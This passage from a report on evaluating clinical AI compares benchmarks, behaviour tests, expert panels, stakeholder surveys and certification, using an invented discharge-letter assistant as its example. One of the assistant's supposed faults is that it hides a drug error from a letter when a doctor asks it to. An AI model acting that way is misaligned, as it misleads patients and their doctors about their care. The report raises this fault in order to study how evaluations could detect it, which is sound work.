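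To monitor a system well, an organisation has to check ordinary uses as well as complaints. A patient whose record went to a stranger may never find out, and a patient who wrongly got a low priority may blame the queue. If evaluators check n uses at random and find no failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To rule out a rate of one in 2,000, the rate of leaks in the example, they would have to check about 6,000 emails without finding a leak, which would take 200 hours at two minutes each. An automated judge could do the first pass, but somebody would have to check how many leaks it misses.

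Monitoring can also conflict with the values it is meant to protect, because somebody has to read patients' emails to check whether the agent keeps them private. The clinic could remove names or check only the agent's outgoing messages, but it might miss some attacks. The clinic also needs to record which version of the system handled each email, because results for one version may not apply to the next.

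Outsiders can do some of the monitoring without seeing private data. Full Fact, for example, asks the same questions every day. Outsiders can notice when a chatbot's answers change or become outdated, but they can't see what happens in a clinic's inbox. To learn that, they would need access to the clinic's records or a requirement that the clinic report failures.

Finding a fault helps only if someone can act on it. A rule for suspending a system, like the one the experts proposed for the genetic risk tool in Seoul, has to specify how low accuracy must fall before the system is suspended, who decides, and what staff will do while it is off. An emergency department that no longer trains nurses to sort patients themselves may find it very hard to switch off its sorting system.

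Monitoring also detects a failure only after it has affected someone, and a clinic can't recall a leaked record. The clinic could limit the damage by letting the agent handle 1% of its emails at first. It would then expect one leak every two months instead of 50 a month. But with only 1,000 emails a month, it would have to wait about six months for a 95% chance that at least one leak had occurred, and it would still have to notice the leak.

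## How do the approaches compare?

Suppose a hospital wants to buy an assistant that reads a patient's notes and drafts the discharge letter. This letter tells the patient and their family doctor what happened in hospital and what should happen next. A hospital doctor has to check and sign every draft. Suppose also that there are four problems nobody has noticed yet:

- After long stays, the assistant often leaves out the follow-up plan.
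- If a doctor asks it to keep a drug error out of the letter, it does so.
- Doctors on night shifts sign its drafts without reading them.
- It puts sensitive diagnoses in letters that patients' relatives are likely to open.

The hospital is invented, but researchers have studied real tools of this kind, so we can say roughly what each approach would find.

### Running a benchmark

The most relevant benchmark is *MedHELM*, which applies HELM's approach to medicine. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 clinicians to list 121 medical tasks in 22 groups, and assembled 35 sets of test items that cover every group. The nine models they tested, all from early 2025 or before, scored 0.74 to 0.85 out of 1 for writing clinical notes, but only 0.53 to 0.63 for administrative work.

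The hospital could use such results to rule out models that write poor notes. It might also find the missing follow-up plans, if the test items included long stays and the graders looked for a plan. But the score for a particular kind of work may depend on a single dataset, because 15 of the 22 groups have only one.

The grading is a weak point. Three language models graded the free-text answers, and Bedi and colleagues compared the models' grades with clinicians' on 56 answers. Agreement was 0.47, where 1 is perfect, slightly above the clinicians' agreement with one another (0.43), but the interval around 0.47 runs from 0.10 to 0.69. On the 31 answers from ACI-Bench, in which models write up consultations, the graders' agreement with clinicians was only 0.305, compared with 0.445 for a crude measure of how much wording an answer shares with a reference text. Writing up a consultation is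 fairly close to drafting a discharge letter, so the hospital should have some of its own doctors grade answers too.

The managers would get a ranking, scores by type of task, and an estimate of cost. The upper bound on the cost of testing one model ranged from $805 to $1,806. GPT-4o mini was the cheapest to test, and the automated graders accounted for $766 of its $805. The benchmark doesn't cover the night shift or patients' relatives, so the managers would learn nothing about either.

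### Testing behaviour

A test of values in behaviour is the approach most likely to reveal whether the assistant will hide a drug error. An evaluator could write scenarios in which a simulated doctor asks it to leave the error out, and count how often it agrees. The hospital would probably have to write these scenarios itself, because ImpactBench covers how a chatbot affects the person talking to it, whereas this assistant talks to a doctor about someone else.

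If doctors revise drafts one instruction at a time, a test that gives all the instructions at once may be too easy. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a study in which the performance of 15 leading models fell by about 39% on average, across six kinds of task, when the instructions came over several turns.

The managers would get a pass rate for each behaviour, along with the conversations behind it. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also summarise results in "nutrition labels", like those on food, for people who don't read technical papers. If the system often failed the test for hiding errors, the managers would have good reason to demand changes before buying. A high pass rate would reassure them only about the behaviours somebody had thought to test, so the test could miss a problem such as relatives opening the post.

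### Bringing in experts

Someone has to visit the wards, or at least interview staff, to learn that doctors sign drafts unread at night. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that a London hospital group developed. The team watched junior doctors write discharge summaries to see which documents they opened and in what order. When the team ran GPT-4 on real notes, the default content filter blocked some of them because it classed their language as violent, and the team had to change the filter's settings. A benchmark with tidier notes might not have revealed this problem, which could have left some patients without a draft.

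The experts would first need to agree on what they are assessing. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for structured assessments and audits, requires a clearly defined object, which assessors may have to separate from a larger system. Here the object could be the draft or the signed letter. Experts who look only at drafts will miss what happens on the night shift, while those who look only at signed letters may not see how poor the drafts were before careful doctors on the day shift corrected them.

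Holistic evaluation takes a lot of work even with a ready-made questionnaire. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), eight people applied ALTAI to a driver-assistance system. Two drafted an assessment, two more helped refine it with ethics in mind, and the other four reviewed it from an industrial perspective. All eight had already read the EU guidelines and attended workshops in the project that developed the system.

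A panel can also miss faults that show up only when someone reads many letters. If 5% of letters lack a follow-up plan, experts who read 20 letters at random have a 36% chance (0.95^20) of seeing none of them. The managers would get a list of problems with proposed remedies.

### Asking patients and staff

Patients are the most likely to object to a letter that reveals their diagnosis to relatives. They are less likely to notice omissions, because they often don't know what the letter should contain. In *A quality improvement project of patient perception of AI-generated discharge summaries*, Bass, Bodimeade and Choudhury (2025) showed 47 parents of children having their tonsils out two letters by ChatGPT and two by doctors, without saying which were which. The parents rated ChatGPT's letters higher for medical information and ease of reading. But ChatGPT's letters were about hypothetical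 patients, so their accuracy couldn't be checked against medical records.

According to the systematic review *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, limited evidence suggests that patients may also be very satisfied with letters that readability formulas rate as complex. In one comparison included in the review, 12 of 16 letters by AI tools required a reading age of 18 or over, while six of eight letters by people suited readers aged 12 to 15. *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension* tested understanding directly and found that a patient-friendly format alone did not help enough with harder material, such as how to prevent complications. The researchers also had to drop five of the points they had meant to test because GPT-4 had omitted or made up information.

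Carenzo and colleagues asked staff whether they would be willing to sign their name to the summary. The share answering "no" fell from 47% in the first round of development to 18% in the second. Between the rounds, the team added the answer "yes, with minor changes", which 28% chose. The share answering plain "yes" barely changed, from 53% to 54%, so the new option may explain much of the apparent improvement. In the final test of nine cases, the doctors, who had also helped to write the prompt and choose the cases, answered "yes" three times, "yes, with minor changes" five times and "no" once.

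The managers would learn from interviews and surveys what people want and where they disagree. For instance, a family doctor may want every diagnosis in the letter, while the patient wants one left out. But night-shift doctors may not admit that they sign letters without reading them, especially to their managers.

### The same drafts, judged in two ways

Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, studied a Dutch hospital tool that uses GPT-4o to draft summaries from patients' electronic records. For each of 292 patients, they compared the tool's draft with the doctor's own summary. Two clinicians, who weren't told which was which, rated both texts from 1 to 5 on three criteria and said whether they would trust each one for routine use.

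| | AI drafts | Doctors' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (median) | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Correctness (median) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness (median) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Total out of 15 (median) | 14 | 14 |
| Both clinicians would trust it | 85.3% | 95.5% |

The drafts and the doctors' summaries had similar total scores because the drafts were less complete but more concise, and these differences largely cancelled out. Twenty drafts (6.8%) scored 2 or less for completeness. Half of those omitted what had happened to the patient in hospital, and 45% had no plan for further care. Both clinicians rejected nine drafts (3.1%) but none of the doctors' summaries.

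Mehri and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may have recognised the style of AI text and trusted it less for that reason. Alternatively, a yes-or-no question may be better at picking out the few seriously bad drafts, which barely affect a median. Checking whether the rejected drafts were also the incomplete ones would help decide between these explanations.

The hospital discharged 1,065 patients in the week of the study. If 3.1% of all drafts were unacceptable to both clinicians, that would be about 33 a week, although the researchers couldn't check whether their 292 cases were typical. In ordinary use, doctors must review and edit the drafts. The study left this step out, so the results don't show how many bad drafts would reach patients. The clinicians reported no invented information, but they didn't have the full records and could easily have missed a plausible invention.

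### The approaches side by side

The table compares the four approaches. A dagger (†) marks a judgement that no cited study has tested directly.

| | Benchmark with many metrics | Test of values in behaviour | Expert assessment | Asking stakeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object assessed | A model on fixed tasks, in Bedi and colleagues | A model in simulated conversations, in Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | A system with the people and organisations around it, in Zicari and colleagues | People's views of a planned tool, in Balloli and colleagues, or of answers, in Kirk and colleagues |
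| Who chooses the values | The researchers, in Liang and colleagues | Experts who submit metrics and the team that edits them, in Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | The EU's expert group, with the panel interpreting its list, in Zicari and colleagues | Participants, within topics the researchers set, in Balloli and colleagues |
| Evidence | Answer keys and automated graders, in Bedi and colleagues | Transcripts and an automated judge, in Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Interviews, documents and data, in the process of Kim and colleagues | Group discussions, in Balloli and colleagues, or ratings, in Kirk and colleagues |
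| Repeatability | High if the test items are public† | Fairly high: the judge's agreement with itself was 0.73 in Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Unknown, because no study compares two panels† | Limited: samples of 100 people ranked models differently in Kirk and colleagues |
| Cost | At most $805 to $1,806 per model, in Bedi and colleagues | High for writing the metrics, low for each further model† | 49 to 98 hours of interviews for a full assessment, on figures from Kim and colleagues | Low for a few discussions, high for a representative sample† |
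| Treatment of conflicts | An average hides them unless readers also see separate scores† | Forced choices show which value a model gives up, in Chiu and colleagues | The panel names tensions and proposes remedies, in Beuthan and colleagues | Visible if researchers report groups separately, as Kirk and colleagues did |
| Form of result | Scores, win rates and costs, in Bedi and colleagues | Pass rates with transcripts, in Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Problems and recommendations, in Zicari and colleagues | Themes, in Balloli and colleagues, or rankings by group, in Kirk and colleagues |

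The columns overlap in practice. *E-LENS* points out that Z-Inspection's set-up phase includes questions about what stakeholders expect, so a good expert assessment already includes some of what the last column covers. High repeatability also doesn't guarantee quality. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 16% of the papers tested any of their benchmark's statistical properties and about 22% didn't define what they claimed to measure.

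### What surveys of the methods found

Surveys mostly classify methods rather than test them against one another. *Ethical AI Governance* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) reviewed 392 papers and based its main findings on 34. The most common methods were conceptual, meaning nobody had tested them or worked out how to apply them. The automated methods dealt with technical matters that already had metrics, above all fairness. Methods that covered many values at once were mainly conceptual or manual, and the manual ones were questionnaires. A hospital could therefore automate some checks on its assistant, but people would have to do most of the overall assessment.

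McCormack and Bendechache favour a combination in which software measures and a person sets the thresholds. They also warn that a company may be unable to answer questions about parts that others supplied. The Dutch hospital was in a similar position, because the software company chose the model and kept the exact prompt secret.

Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) explain in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* that technical requirements are easier to test because evaluators can often rely on established metrics and procedures. Human-centred requirements also involve ethical, legal and cultural questions. For example, a program can check whether the dose in a letter matches the one in the record, but it is much harder to judge whether a doctor who signs 40 drafts in a night still controls their content. The amount of research doesn't explain the difference. Of the 183 publications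 that Kowald and colleagues discuss, 21 concern robustness and accuracy and 20 concern human agency and oversight, though they selected these papers rather than trying to count the whole field.

In a later survey, Mehrotra and colleagues describe measures ranging from opinion scales to ethical charters. They find no consensus on what counts as a valid measurement and conclude that integration across approaches "remains elusive".

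Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, try to close one of the gaps. They observe that guidelines such as ALTAI take a broad view but don't quantify anything, while technical tools quantify only narrow aspects. Their solution treats the requirements and their components as a network and scores them with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages by their links. In its standard form, the score of item i is:

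score_i = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ_j (score_j / links_j)

N is the number of items, d is a constant (usually 0.85), and links_j is the number of links leaving item j. The sum covers every item j that links to i. They also use TrustRank, a variant in which trust spreads from a few items already judged trustworthy. The aim is to make self-assessment less subjective, but somebody still has to choose the links and the starting items, so much of the subjectivity moves into those choices, where readers may find it harder to spot.

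Nobody seems to have evaluated one system with two of the four general approaches and compared the findings. Copenhagen's emergency-call system comes close, since it had both an expert assessment and a randomised trial. On a smaller scale, *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* describes a letter that GPT-4 rewrote in simpler language. Two doctors checked it against the original, and the researchers compared how well readers understood the two versions.

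The doctors agreed on accuracy 81.8% of the time, but their kappa was 0, so they agreed no more often than chance would predict. Their agreement is therefore little evidence that they could tell accurate statements from inaccurate ones.

### What would an outside certificate need?

Few hospitals could afford all four approaches for every product they buy, but an outside body could do much of the work once and issue a certificate. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that without certification, careful developers get little reward. It compares AI to what the economist George Akerlof called a "market for lemons" in 1970, where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones and so discount every seller's claims. It cites a survey of 56 people who work in venture capital, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely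 to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues used published documents to score ten existing instruments, including the EU's AI Act, NIST's framework, HELM Safety and several standards and labels. None got the top grade for showing that a system benefits the people it affects. Only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss scheme, got the top grade for giving buyers a recognisable signal, while six instruments got the lowest. The paper's text mentions eight criteria, but its table has only seven. The Digital Trust Council published the paper, and one of the paper's authors is affiliated with the council, so it would be good for someone else to repeat the scoring.

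They set five requirements for a certification scheme:

- It produces standardised results that buyers can compare.
- It evaluates systems in use, throughout their lives, and not just the models inside them.
- It measures benefits as well as risks.
- An independent body with no conflict of interest with the AI industry carries out the evaluation.
- Buyers, investors and regulators can easily use the result.

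For the hospital's assistant, a certifier would have to examine signed letters as well as drafts, and find out whether patients and family doctors were better informed than before. The first two requirements are hard to combine, because a comparable grade for the product can't show how carefully each hospital's doctors read the drafts. The certifier could attach conditions to the certificate, such as a doctor's review of each letter, but the hospital would still need to check that it meets them.

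The proposed certificate would have tiers. Developers could reach the lowest tier with evidence that many of them already have, and would need stronger evidence of good outcomes to move up. One model is LEED, a rating system for green buildings, which awards four levels and doesn't require a perfect result on any single criterion. That makes the system easy to join, but it also lets strengths make up for weaknesses, which could be dangerous if a tool's clear writing made up for its omitting medication.

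### Cost, independence and false assurance

Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer the objection that certification would cost too much by arguing that leading AI companies already produce test results, monitoring logs and incident records, so certifiers would mainly have to standardise and verify them. This argument is more convincing for a large AI company than for a small supplier of hospital software, and even a large company's records won't show what happens during a night shift at a particular hospital.

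Certifiers may also depend on the industry they judge. If developers pay for certificates and can choose who issues them, a strict certifier will lose business. Papakonstantinou and colleagues acknowledge the risk of industry capture and call for public-interest governance, disclosure of methods and conflicts of interest, and regular checks that different certifiers reach consistent results. Such checks would provide the comparison between panels that expert assessments lack. These safeguards don't settle who would pay, which probably matters more than any of them.

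A certificate can also make buyers less careful. Suppose 20 products on the market have a serious fault, and a certifier detects 16 of them while a hospital's own checks would detect 14. The hospital is exposed to six faulty products if it relies only on its own checks, four if it relies only on the certificate, and about one if it uses both and they fail independently (20 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 1.2). The real figure for both together would probably be higher, since they are likely to miss the same subtle faults. The certificate is still more useful as an addition to local checks than as a replacement for them.

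Finally, buyers may ignore certificates and choose by price or convenience. Papakonstantinou and colleagues acknowledge this risk and want purchasing rules, insurers and regulators to take certificates into account. They cite as a precedent SOC 2, a voluntary auditing standard for how companies protect customers' data, which became effectively compulsory after large customers began to demand it from suppliers.

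### What the law requires of outside assessors

McCormack and Bendechache note that European law relies mainly on self-assessment. Article 43 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers do their own assessments for most of the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, assess some biometric systems, as well as products, such as many medical devices, that already need an outside assessment under other laws. Article 31 requires notified bodies to be independent of the providers they assess.

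Papakonstantinou and colleagues write that the duties for high-risk systems start in August 2026. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026), the EU has since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

These duties may never apply to an assistant that drafts discharge letters. Mehri and colleagues state that the Dutch tool isn't a medical device under current European rules because it supports documentation rather than diagnosis or treatment. That is their view, not a regulator's decision, and a letter that omits a drug can still harm a patient.

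ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary standard for how an organisation manages AI, and organisations can be certified against it. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. A certified supplier could still sell an assistant that leaves follow-up plans out of its letters, since the certificate covers the supplier's management of AI, not the quality of the letters.

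The US state of Connecticut passed a law in 2026 creating a pilot programme for independent verification organisations. According to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, these will assess whether AI systems meet the state's safety and governance objectives. For now, a hospital that wants an outsider to examine its letter-writing assistant will probably have to ask for this in the purchase contract, along with access to the prompt and the right to test new versions.
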